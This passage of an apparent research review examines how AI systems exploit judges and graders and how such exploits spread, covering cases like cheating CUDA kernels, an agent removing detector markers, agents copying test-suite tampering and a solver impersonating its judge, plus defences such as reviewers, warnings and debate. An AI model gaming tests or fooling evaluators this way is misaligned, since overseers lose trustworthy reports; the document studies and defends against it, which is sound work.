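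Using a second learned judge for selection is a weaker safeguard. Jaderberg and colleagues tried something similar with 45 pairs of networks, each with a generator that produced images and a discriminator that learned to tell them from real ones. The generators trained against their discriminators, but a separate image classifier provided the scores for selection and a third network provided the final scores. Compared with the best runs without copying, the selection score rose from 6.39 to 6.80 and the final score from 6.45 to 6.89. The final score would probably have risen less if selection had mainly found errors peculiar to the selection classifier. But the two scoring networks could share errors, as Zhou's language-model judges did. Selection by Zhou's Llama judge, the hardest of them to fool, would probably have slowed the learner's exploit without stopping it.

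Dividing learners into separate subpopulations limits how far an exploit can spread by copying. Suppose the 20 learners form four groups of five, and in each round the worst learner in each group copies the best in the same group. An exploit that starts in one learner takes over its group in four rounds and stops there, at a quarter of the learners. Comparing that group with the others can also reveal the exploit. However, selection is less effective in smaller groups. In Jaderberg and colleagues' Atari experiments, populations of ten or fewer gave more variable and sometimes poorer results. The protection also ends if developers move the best learner from one group to another.

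### Evolutionary systems that gamed their scorers

Some systems select programs instead of weights. A language model writes variants of a program, an evaluator scores them, and the best variants go into the prompt for the next round. The model's weights stay fixed, so these systems contain no learners in the strict sense, but each program can inherit an exploit from the programs it was based on.

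*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) draws parents from the top 20% of the pool, with probability proportional to score, and keeps only the best programs in the pool. This rule is close to the one in the example with 20 learners. If the eligible parents are one exploiting program that scores 10 and three non-exploiting programs that score 5 each, the exploiting program has a 40% (10/25) chance of becoming the parent each time.

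In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system, had produced kernels 10 to 100 times faster than standard code. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found that they cheated the evaluation. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a statement in which the company acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check.

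*EvoEngineer* (2025) retested the released kernels. The speedup fell from 1.13 times to 0.82 times, meaning the kernels were slower than the code they were supposed to improve, and the number of successful tasks fell from 63 to 22. The original figures came from unpublished scripts, so the comparison is rough. A new run of the system with the flaw fixed achieved a median speedup of 1.10 times. The search method could therefore find real improvements, though much smaller ones than Sakana AI had announced.

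The company's revised account, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports a similar result. The system's average speedup on 200 tasks from a public benchmark was 3.13 times, but 1.49 times without the tasks that had exploitable flaws. In each round, the prompt contains up to five kernels that passed the tests, ordered from slowest to fastest. A cheating kernel that appears fastest would therefore come last, as the example to improve on.

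These kernels cheated checks that were programmed rather than learned. Lange and colleagues also added three learned judges, which are language-model verifiers that each check for a different kind of error. Each verifier was tested on a set of only 30 kernels, and their accuracy ranged from 73% to 82%. They select four of eight candidates for a test on real hardware. Wrongly passing them gets a kernel into that test but earns it no credit for speed, so a kernel gains less by exploiting them than by exploiting a judge that supplies the reward.

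*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The agent's language model stays frozen, and a growing archive holds its descendants. In the main experiment, the system raised its score on a software benchmark from 20% to 50%. In another experiment, the goal was to stop the agent from pretending to have used tools. A programmed detector scored the agent from 0 to 2 by checking its output for special markers. After two modifications, one descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The best descendant that didn't cheat scored 1.67. The detector's code was hidden from the agent in this run, and agents cheated more often when they could see it.

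The archive made the cheating easy to trace. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's own account, reports that the record of every change revealed it. The selection rule also spreads exploits more slowly than overwriting does. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is roughly proportional to its score and falls as it has more offspring. With equal numbers of offspring, the cheating agent would be chosen only about 1.2 times as often as the honest agent, which scored 1.67. The honest agent also stays in the archive, so later generations can still descend from it.

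*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later report, comes closer to showing the exploitation of a learned judge. It describes a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system from Google DeepMind. Some loopholes came from programs that checked a mathematical condition only at selected points. The report also lists unreliable answers from cheap language models as a loophole. This suggests that AlphaEvolve exploited a learned model's errors, but it gives little evidence about how such an exploit spreads.

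*SpecBench* (2026) offers a way to measure this kind of cheating. Its agents improve code over 100 steps using a public score, and a private test measures whether the improvement is real. For kernels, the private test runs the new code while training a full model. Running the private test on each program's ancestors too would show whether the program inherited its exploit.

### One set of weights for several roles

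When roles share weights, an exploit can pass from one to another without any copying step. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, a reward on one problem strengthened the same mistake on others. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* that sharing weights can also protect against exploitation, because the other roles restrict how the weights can change.

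One language model learns three roles. The Actor translates a planning problem from ordinary language into a formal specification. A conventional program, the solver, looks for a plan that satisfies the specification. The Judge learns to predict whether the solver will succeed, and the Editor repairs specifications that fail. The Actor earns 1 point if the solver succeeds, plus 0.3 times the Judge's score. It can exploit this reward by writing an easier problem than the one it received, for instance by weakening the goal.

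The argument concerns a small change in the weights, Δθ. Its exploitative gain is g · Δθ, where

g = (gradient of the Actor's reward) − a × (gradient of true quality)

and a is a positive constant. The gain is largest when the change points in the same direction as g. For a change of length 1, it equals the length of g. If g has P components that vary independently with the same typical size σ, its length is about σ√P.

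An Actor with its own network can change all P weights. With a shared network, Zhang, Mao and colleagues consider only changes that leave the Judge and Editor unaffected. If every change to the shared weights would affect the Judge or Editor, the Actor can change only its h private weights, and the largest gain is about σ√h. Each role's private weights make up about 1.67% of the model, so sharing would reduce the largest gain to about 13% (√0.0167) of what a separate Actor of the same size could achieve.

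That figure assumes that g is equally likely to point in any direction. In general, the ratio of the two gains is √f, where f is the share of g's squared length that lies in the Actor's private weights. If 4 of a model's 100 weights are private, f is about 4% under that assumption, and sharing cuts the gain to about 20% of its original size. If 64% of the squared length lies in the private weights instead, the Actor keeps 80% of the gain, and if only 0.25% does, it keeps 5%.

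There is little reason to expect the even case, because exploits tend to be specific habits, such as a stock opening or a weakened goal, and some weights influence a given habit far more than others do. The Actor's private weights affect only the Actor's output, so they may account for much more of g than their share of the weights. They may account for less if the habit depends on how the shared network represents the task. Experimenters could find out by measuring f for a known exploit.

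The assumption that the Judge and Editor constrain every shared direction is even more doubtful. Zhang, Mao and colleagues give a second formula, σ√(h + k), for the case where k shared directions affect neither role. Their main training run used about 12,000 calls to the solver. Even if each call provided 1,000 independent constraints, the total would be at most about 12 million, for a shared network with more than six billion weights. By the second formula, the Actor would keep about 98% of the gain. The two roles might be sensitive to more directions on tasks outside the training set, but training can't enforce constraints that don't arise in its data.

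The argument also leaves out changes that benefit several roles at once. The Editor earns its reward when the solver succeeds, and the Judge learns to predict the same success. Weakening a goal can therefore raise the Editor's reward as well as the Actor's. An update that teaches the Editor to weaken goals could make the Actor do so too, and the Editor's reward would not counteract this.

The full system exploited the solver less than a model trained on solver success alone. Of its successful specifications, 6.4% failed to match the original task, compared with 35.7% for the other model. Removing the Judge raised the full system's figure to 33.3%, so most of the protection seems to come from the Judge rather than from shared weights. A version with three separate models solved no problems in the one domain where the experimenters compared it with the full system, so the comparison can't show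 whether separate models exploit the solver more. A fair test would need shared and separate versions that solve about the same number of problems.

### Documents about exploits

Training data can change how often a model exploits its evaluator even if the data contain no examples of an exploit. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a 2025 Anthropic blog post, using two sets of artificial documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. One set described Claude, Anthropic's language model, as prone to reward hacking, and the other described it as never doing so.

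The experimenters trained several models on each set of documents and then gave them tasks with an incentive to cheat, such as writing a positive review of a phone with known problems. In the largest of a series of internal models, training on the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while training on the second lowered it to 3.5%. In Claude Haiku, the first set raised the rate from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the second lowered it to 2.9%. In each of two smaller models, one of the sets did not have the expected effect. Language models classified the responses, and some of the criteria were vague, such as whether a text was pretentious, so the direction of the changes is more informative than the exact rates.

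Training on these documents gives a model a tendency to exploit rather than a finished exploit, but that tendency can help it find one sooner. In a programming test, Haiku models were first trained briefly with rewards only for the format of their answers. The model trained without extra documents then tried to overwrite the grader's test in 0.02% of cases, and the model trained on the first set of documents tried in 0.09%. At 256 responses per training step, as in Lyu and colleagues' runs, these rates would mean about one attempt every 20 steps and one every four. Only the second model succeeded, in 0.03% of cases, which would be about once every 13 steps.

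More realistic training afterwards eliminated or nearly eliminated attempts to overwrite the test and left only weak effects on milder behaviour. Effects tended to last longer under reinforcement learning than under training on supplied examples. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning uses the model's own outputs, which may already reflect the tendency.

A tendency can also return after it seems to have gone. In a further experiment, models showed very little reasoning about how to maximise reward after ordinary training on examples. They then trained in an environment that rewarded cheating. All of them cheated more, but those that had earlier been trained on the first set of documents reasoned about reward substantially more often. Low rates of cheating before reinforcement learning are therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't inherited a tendency to cheat.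 The experiment used about 150 million tokens of documents on a single theme, which is far more concentrated than ordinary training data. It therefore can't show how much a few published reports of an exploit would matter.

### Learning from an exploiting teacher

Distillation is a more direct route because it trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. If some of those outputs contain an exploit, the student can learn it before receiving any reward from the judge. Keeping only the outputs that score well makes the exploit more common in the training data, as it did with the news summaries.

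Suppose 20% of a teacher's answers contain an exploit, and the judge accepts 90% of those answers but only 60% of honest ones. Of 100 answers, 18 exploiting and 48 honest ones pass, so the exploit makes up 27% of the student's training data. If the student imitates the data exactly and then becomes the teacher for another student, the share rises to 36% in the new student's training data. Each generation multiplies the odds of exploiting by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and after four generations more than half of the answers contain the exploit. A trusted check that rejects exploiting answers would remove them in the first generation.

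These figures are predictions from simple assumptions, including exact imitation, which real students don't achieve. Zhou's experiments lend some support, because a model trained to prefer answers it had itself accepted went on to write more convincing wrong ones. But that model was its own teacher, so the experiments can't show how well an exploit transfers to a different model. To measure that, experimenters could train one student on accepted answers from a teacher that exploits the judge, and a second student on accepted answers from the same teacher before it learned the exploit. Neither student would train on the judge's reward. If the judge then accepted more of the first student's wrong answers than of the second's, the first student would have inherited the difference through its training data.

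## How agents copy exploits from one another's work

An agent can also copy an exploit by reading another agent's work, with no change to its weights. It might read code, a plan, notes in a shared memory or a record of which submissions the evaluator accepted. Once this text is in its prompt, the agent imitates it as it would any other example. A fresh copy of the agent that never sees the text behaves as before. But if the agent is being trained, the evaluator may reward the copied exploit, and the update then builds it into the weights.

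Agents, like learners in training, can arrive at the same exploit independently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents built on one model started a programming project at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Copied exploits can also look different from one another. In one of Vaid's experiments, every agent that cheated wrote original code, so a search for duplicated text would have missed the connection. The best evidence of copying is a comparison between agents that saw the exploit and otherwise identical agents that didn't.

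### Source agents and a stricter grader

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained agents to exploit a test suite and then let other models read their work. (The lead author of this Meta study is not the Hu who led Anthropic's experiment with documents about reward hacking.)

Four open models were trained in three stages. The first used about 47,000 artificial documents that described ways to pass without solving the problem and called these methods misaligned. The second was ordinary instruction training on 50,000 conversations. The third was 500 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,461 hard contest problems, with a reward for passing the tests and a smaller one for the format of the reasoning. The instructions in the third stage didn't mention exploits, but all four models learned to use them.

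Two of these models became the source agents. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters mostly changed how the test software reported its results, and a Gemma model with 12 billion mostly ended the test run before any test could fail. The documents and the practice both seem to have been necessary, since sources that had only one of them passed on almost nothing, at a rate of at most 2.1%.

Submissions could interfere with the ordinary grader, so passing it didn't show that a program worked. Hu and colleagues therefore audited submissions with a stricter grader, which ran each solution separately and compared the answers itself. They counted a submission as an exploit only if a detector found one of three known methods in the code, the ordinary grader passed it and the strict grader failed it. Neither the detector nor the strict grader was enough alone, because the detector could flag code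 that never ran and the strict grader could fail a sound program for an unrelated reason. Manual inspection of 400 submissions labelled as exploits confirmed all of them. The criterion doesn't cover other ways of cheating, such as writing the expected answers into the code, so the reported rates may understate the amount of cheating.

### Which models copied

Fourteen target models, none of them trained to exploit the grader, then attempted 163 new problems. Before each problem, the target read 3, 5 or 10 of a source's submissions to other problems, with a note that each had passed the automated grader. The target had one attempt at each problem and no feedback. In a separate test, the source wrote a plan in ordinary language and the target turned it into code.

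The table shows the share of attempts that were confirmed exploits for seven of the targets.

| Target | 3 Qwen submissions | 10 Qwen submissions | 10 Gemma submissions | A Qwen plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% | 0.2% |
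| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 16.0% |

Small open models thus passed an exploit to much stronger ones, although GPT-5.5 almost never copied it in this setting. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Qwen source's exploit spread further because it was in a separate file that looked like part of an ordinary test setup, whereas a command to stop the program looks out of place in a solution.

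A low copying rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model won't cheat. Llama-3.3-70B never copied the Qwen source's code, yet it carried out the exploit in 16% of attempts when it received a plan. The plan explained the method and the prompt told the model to implement it, so the model didn't have to notice the trick in another model's code. About 72% of the Qwen source's plans proposed an exploit, and nearly all of those stated its purpose openly. With plans from an untrained planner, no target produced a confirmed exploit on a single attempt. The source had trained only as a coder, so what it learned from coding carried over to planning.

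Models that had seemed resistant exploited the grader once they received feedback from it. When a first attempt failed, the target saw the error report and could revise its code, for up to eight rounds in all. After reading ten of the Qwen source's submissions, GPT-5.5 exploited the grader on 24.9% of the problems it had failed at first, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 19.2%. These rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because they exclude problems that the target passed on the first attempt and count an exploit in any later revision. Claude Opus 4.7's rate was 17.9%, probably because it had already exploited the grader on most problems at the first attempt. The results still show that testing a single attempt can miss agents that exploit the grader only after honest work fails.

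### The propagation factor

An exploit that agents copy readily can still die out if honest work crowds it out. Hu and colleagues model this with a chain of agents, each of which reads k accepted submissions from the agent before it. Let θ be the chance that an agent produces the exploit after seeing exactly one example of it among the k. Let u be the chance that an agent passes without the exploit when it has seen no examples. The propagation factor is

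R = kθ / u

If a small share x of one agent's accepted submissions contains the exploit, the share in the next agent's accepted submissions is about R times x. The exploit therefore spreads from a small start when R is above 1 and fades when R is below 1.

Suppose each agent reads five accepted submissions, θ is 0.1, and 2% of accepted submissions contain the exploit. About 10% of the next agents' attempts are then made after reading an exploit, and a tenth of those copy it, so about 1% of all attempts are exploits. If 40% of attempts pass honestly, there is about one exploit for every 40 honest passes, and the exploit's share of accepted submissions rises to about 2.5% (R = 5 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 1.25). If 80% pass honestly, there is about one for every 80, and the share falls to about 1.25% (R = 0.625), even though agents are just as likely to copy an exploit they read.

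Calling u the honest success rate is a simplification, because u includes every pass that isn't a confirmed exploit, even a wrong program that passed some other way. The formula also assumes that the exploit is still rare and that agents never invent it themselves.

An exploit that is already common can persist even when R is below 1. Suppose each agent sees five submissions. If fewer than two use the exploit, the agent never copies it and passes honestly 40% of the time. If two or more use it, the agent copies it 60% of the time and passes honestly 20% of the time. A single example has no effect, so θ and R are both zero. An exploit that starts at 5% of accepted submissions disappears, but one that starts at 50% rises to about 67% at the next step. A developer who adds one heavily exploiting agent to a small team may push the exploit's starting share above a threshold like this.

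### Why hard tasks favour spread

Hard tasks lower u, which leaves fewer honest submissions to dilute the exploit. They may also raise θ, since an agent that can't solve a problem has more reason to try whatever worked for another agent. If harder tasks lower u from 0.4 to 0.2 and raise θ from 0.1 to 0.2, R rises from 1.25 to 5.

Some of Vaid's results support the idea that seeing teammates fail encourages agents to cheat, even when they have no example of cheating to copy. Agents that saw six honest teammates fail a test cheated 14% of the time, while agents that saw an empty record never cheated.

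Hu and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty with chains of six agents built on the same model. Only the first agent read the source's work. On the full set of problems, honest submissions generally diluted the exploit. On problems that the model normally solved at most half the time, the exploit persisted in several chains, and it became more common in Gemini 3.1 Pro chains that started from the Gemma source. For those chains, they estimated R at 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the example included a comment justifying the exploit. Without such a comment, or on the full set of problems, the estimate was below 1.

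The exploit also changed as it passed along Gemini's chains. Later agents placed it inside otherwise normal code and defended it in comments more often, and a language model rated their comments as more persuasive. Qwen3-235B exploited the grader in 15.6% of attempts after reading ten submissions from Gemma, the original source, but in 87.1% after reading ten from the sixth agent. The comments may not fully explain this increase, because the code around the exploit had changed too. Testing otherwise identical code with and without the comments would separate the two effects.

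The evidence that honest work slows the spread is stronger, because the experimenters varied its supply directly. They added solutions that had passed the strict grader to the candidates for Gemini's chains on hard problems. From measured values of θ and u, they calculated that the exploit would stop growing once about 53% of candidates were supplied solutions. It grew when they supplied none, persisted at 36% and declined at 53% and 69%. At 69%, all three chains had stopped passing on exploits by the third agent. A team that shares its past work could likewise stock its library with solutions that a trusted check has approved.

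Coordinators can counteract this dilution without copying anything themselves. In another experiment, a coordinating model assigned each problem to one of four coders after seeing their past code and their pass rates under the ordinary grader. Several coordinating models chose the exploiting coder more often than they chose a version of it without the exploit training. The preference remained when the experimenters removed information about size and cost. If the coders also read each other's accepted work, every extra assignment to the exploiting coder gives the others another example to copy.

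Combining several agents' work produced a similar result. A model saw four candidate programs and their test results, then wrote the team's final answer. One of the four programs came from a source. When the source's program was the only one to pass, the final answer contained the exploit in up to 42.7% of cases, depending on the model. When at least one other program also passed, the rate never exceeded 0.9%.

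### What an accepted cheat teaches

Unlike Hu and colleagues' targets, Vaid's agents had an instruction not to exploit the grader, but many of them cheated anyway. Vaid's 17 preregistered experiments included 20,111 agents, where an agent is either a separate session that submitted work or one round of such a session. About four-fifths of them used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Vaid's problems included a faulty test that correct code always failed, and the rules required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, with labels showing which submissions had passed. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

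Experiments with planted records are more convincing than observations of live teams, where agents aren't randomly assigned to see a cheat. With one accepted cheat in the record, 96% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, compared with 44% when the record had none. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when the record contained an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

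In Hu and colleagues' direct test, by contrast, a Claude model copied more than any other model, and GPT-5.5 hardly copied. The two studies used different model versions and instructions, so neither supports a general ranking of developers. Developers would need to test a particular model in the setting where they plan to use it.

A cheat in the record shows agents that a method works and suggests that the system permits it. To separate these two effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When it was labeled "accepted", 96% copied it. When an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% did. Apparent permission therefore matters, but most agents still used the method after it had lost approval. Honest code couldn't pass in this experiment, so the cheat was the only working example. In the propagation factor, u was zero, and there was no accepted honest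 work to dilute the exploit. Vaid's rates are therefore a poor guide to teams whose honest members usually succeed.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation. When the record for the second problem was empty, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. The difference shrank to 39% against 32% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, although notes that spelled out the method might have a larger effect.

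Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. On another, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

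### Reviewers and warnings

A reviewer can slow the spread by keeping exploits out of the shared work. If it accepts a share h of exploits and a share n of other passing submissions, Hu and colleagues show that R becomes

R × h / n

If R starts at 3.40, a reviewer that accepts 20% of exploits and 90% of other submissions lowers it to about 0.76, and the exploit fades. If the reviewer still accepts 20% of exploits but only half of other submissions, R is 1.36 and the exploit still spreads. Wrongly rejecting honest work wastes effort and removes examples that would have diluted the exploit.

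When reviewers in Hu and colleagues' experiments could send work back to the planner and coder, every model tested as a reviewer reduced the number of exploits in the final submissions, in some cases to zero or nearly zero. But even the models that let almost no exploits through rejected some genuine solutions. In a simpler test with one decision per submission, most reviewers accepted more exploits when they also saw that the tests had passed. Asking coders to review their own work reduced exploits for every coder, but most still produced some.

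The formula for R assumes that rejected work disappears, but in one of Vaid's experiments it stayed in the record with its label. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat (34%) also cheated. Keeping rejected exploits visible can therefore teach them to other agents. Agents can't copy exploits they never see, but Vaid hasn't tested whether removing the rejected ones would stop the spread.

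Warnings helped most when they came before the system had accepted the cheat. When the record had no labels, a team chat message naming the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheating agents from 54 of 84 to 18. In another experiment, 20% of warned agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted. Placement also mattered, as a warning in the record above an honest agent's code barely changed the number of cheating agents, from 81 of 84 to 78.

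Warnings reduced cheating, and two worked better than one. When an unlabelled record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the networks, cheating reached 12% after three rounds when the honest agents gave warnings and 30% when they stayed silent. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which ideas that agents pass on through messages and files failed to spread to agents with an explicit warning about them.

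Vaid planted these warnings, so the results don't measure how often agents would give them unprompted. Unprompted warnings could be rare whether learners share a score or have separate ones, since neither arrangement rewards a learner for exposing a teammate's exploit.

### Which findings should hold for learned judges

Both studies used automated tests, not learned judges, to decide what passed. Vaid's AI reviewer was a language model, but it rejected nearly every cheat, so the agents weren't exploiting its errors. The argument that exploits of learned judges spread the same way is based on how copying works and on a few indirect experiments.

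The propagation factor should also apply to learned judges, because its derivation does not depend on how the grader works. The learned judge replaces the ordinary grader, and a trusted check replaces the strict one. Exploits should therefore still spread more easily on hard tasks. A coordinator that relies on the judge's scores should also prefer whichever agent exploits them.

The effect of past approval probably carries over too, since an agent sees that something scored well, not how the evaluator scored it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave language models memories of past actions and the feedback they earned, in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose an action that had earned good feedback but harmed the people they were meant to serve. None did so without the memories. The researchers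 wrote the histories to tempt the models, so the figure doesn't show how often such temptations arise in practice. But the feedback didn't come from a test suite, and an agent could presumably learn the same lesson from another agent's history.

An exploit of a learned judge can also be plain text that changes an agent's behaviour. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model rewrote another's instructions to raise a judge's scores. The rewriting model detected that the judge favoured certain keywords and added an instruction to open every explanation with a passage full of them. The judge's pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. No weights changed, and any other agent given those instructions could have used the same exploit. Each test set for this kind of work had fewer than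 20 cases, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

An evaluator's feedback can lead a model to an exploit even when there is no other author to copy. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), a language model revised essays in response to ratings and comments from a second model acting as judge. The judge's ratings rose while human ratings of quality stayed flat or fell. The severity of the reward hacking depended partly on how much context the writer and the judge shared.

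How readily agents would copy such exploits is harder to predict. An agent can recognise interference with a test suite as cheating, refuse to copy it and warn its teammates. A confident tone or a plausible wrong answer looks like good work, so an agent would have no reason to refuse to copy it, which would raise θ. But exploits of a learned judge may also be harder to copy, because they may be loose patterns that a reader can't pick out from one example, whereas a trick against a test suite may fit in a few lines that work on every problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found recurring ways in which learners exploited judges that grade against a list of criteria, such as meeting only part of a criterion with several requirements. An agent might miss that pattern in a teammate's answer but follow it easily if a plan described it.

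Experimenters could estimate θ, how often agents copy from one example, by showing one group of agents four correct answers and one wrong answer that the judge had accepted. A comparison group would see five correct answers. All the examples would come from questions other than those the agents must answer. If the judge then accepted more wrong answers from the first group, the difference would estimate θ.

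The finding about review is the least likely to carry over, because Hu and colleagues' reviewers could recognise the exploits as tampering, while a language model that reviews a learned judge's decisions may share the judge's errors. After Zhou's learner had trained, the Llama judge, the hardest to fool, accepted 57% of wrong answers and 65% of right ones. A reviewer with those acceptance rates would multiply R by 57/65, or about 0.88, which would stop the spread only if R were already below about 1.14.

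## Whether an opponent in debate protects the judge

A reviewer that shares the judge's errors misses answers that exploit them, and a policy's teammate, which receives the same score from the judge, loses reward by objecting. Debate offers a way round both problems. It rewards a critic for persuading the judge that an answer is wrong, so the judge only has to recognise a flaw once the critic points it out.

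### The argument for debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two copies of a model to argue in front of a human judge. Each copy chooses its own answer to a question, and both may choose the same one. They then take turns making short statements. The judge picks a winner, and the reward is constant-sum.

The proposal works only if flaws are easier to point out than to hide, the judge can follow the criticism, and the critic gains more by exposing real flaws than by inventing them. Irving and colleagues sum this up as the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show whether it holds in a given setting.

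A small example shows how debate could help a weak judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. The judge can add and can check whether one number is prime, but can't count all the primes. Alice must say how many primes are in each half of the range, and if her two figures add up to seven, at least one is false. Say she correctly gives four below 8, but gives three from 8 to 15, though there are only two. Her opponent, Bob, disputes the upper half, Alice divides it again, and after four rounds they disagree about a single number. If Alice says that 15 is prime, the judge finds that it equals 3 × 5 and Bob wins. Exposing a false count of the primes below a million would take about 20 rounds.

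Irving and colleagues prove that a fast judge of a debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The same judge, checking a single learner's answers, can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. The proof assumes that Bob can always tell which half contains the false count and that the judge never gets the last step wrong, but neither is guaranteed with trained models.

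Irving and colleagues also tested debate with a learned judge, a network that recognised handwritten digits from a few bright pixels. It identified 59.4% of digits from six pixels chosen at random. One player named the true digit, the other named a false one, and they took turns revealing six pixels between them. A search program that could consult the judge chose both players' moves, so the liar could look for the judge's errors. The honest player won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar needed only one of the nine false digits to work.

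The successful lies were often claims that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. The rules allowed players to reveal only bright pixels, so the honest player couldn't show the dark gap where an 8 would have a stroke. The players also couldn't lie about a pixel, which makes the game a poor guide to debates in words, where a critic can invent a flaw.

### A solver and a critic against one frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues published the most direct test with language models in August 2026. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, the solver, and Bob, the critic. The frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, and the judge could solve about two-thirds of them itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a new model might overtake the older one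 that supervises it.

At its peak, Alice's accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% when she trained alone against the judge, 74.7% with Bob as a critic, and 77.3% when a programmed check of the true answer replaced the judge. Debate therefore recovered this share of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of the true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The share that debate recovered is less certain than the two-point gain used to calculate it, because the peak figure for true answers comes from a single run. If that peak were 75.85%, the bottom of its 95% interval, the share would be 66%.

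Accuracy after the peak matters more, because developers would use debate on tasks where they don't have the true answers, and they wouldn't know when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues could locate the peaks because they had those answers. When Alice trained alone, her reward kept rising after the peak while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak.

To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Let TP and FP be the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. Then

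MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 54 of them and 10 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.66. If Alice learns to fool the judge, so that it accepts 57 right answers and 30 wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.29. If Bob instead persuades the judge to reject right answers, so that it accepts only 24 right answers and 2 wrong ones, the MCC is 0.39. In the experiment, the MCC fell steadily when Alice trained alone and stayed stable for much longer in debate.

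The transcripts show some of what Bob prevented. Without him, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. She also adopted an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but she didn't develop the other habits.

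Bob may not fully explain debate's advantage, because Alice also trained more slowly in the debate runs. A comparison with a weakened judge gives some further support for debate. Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited the verdict to fewer than 50 words. Its MCC then held up worst when Alice trained alone, better with a critic, and best when Alice could also reply to the critic. With the reply, Alice was nearly as accurate as she was in debate with the standard judge. The reply did not help the standard judge, presumably because the critique alone already kept its verdicts accurate.

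Irving and colleagues worried that training might cycle. Once both debaters are honest, they could forget how to expose lies, and one could then start lying again. Kenton and colleagues tested for this by matching each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Both improved early and roughly stabilised after about 40% of training, with no clear cycles.

They also tried to protect the judge without a critic. In one experiment, the judge saw two of Alice's solutions and chose the one it thought better, which earned 1 point while the other earned nothing. They hoped a correct solution would make a false one easier to spot, but Alice exploited the judge faster than when it graded one solution at a time. Correctness often can't decide such a comparison, because both solutions are right or both are wrong. If Alice is right 70% of the time and her attempts are independent,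 both are right in 49% of pairs and both are wrong in 9%, so in 58% of pairs the judge has to choose on something else, such as style. The real share is probably higher, because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. As in the contest between two summarisers, comparing answers doesn't expose a flaw that both contain. Making Alice write short numbered steps also failed, as her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than without them.

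### Critics that exploit the judge

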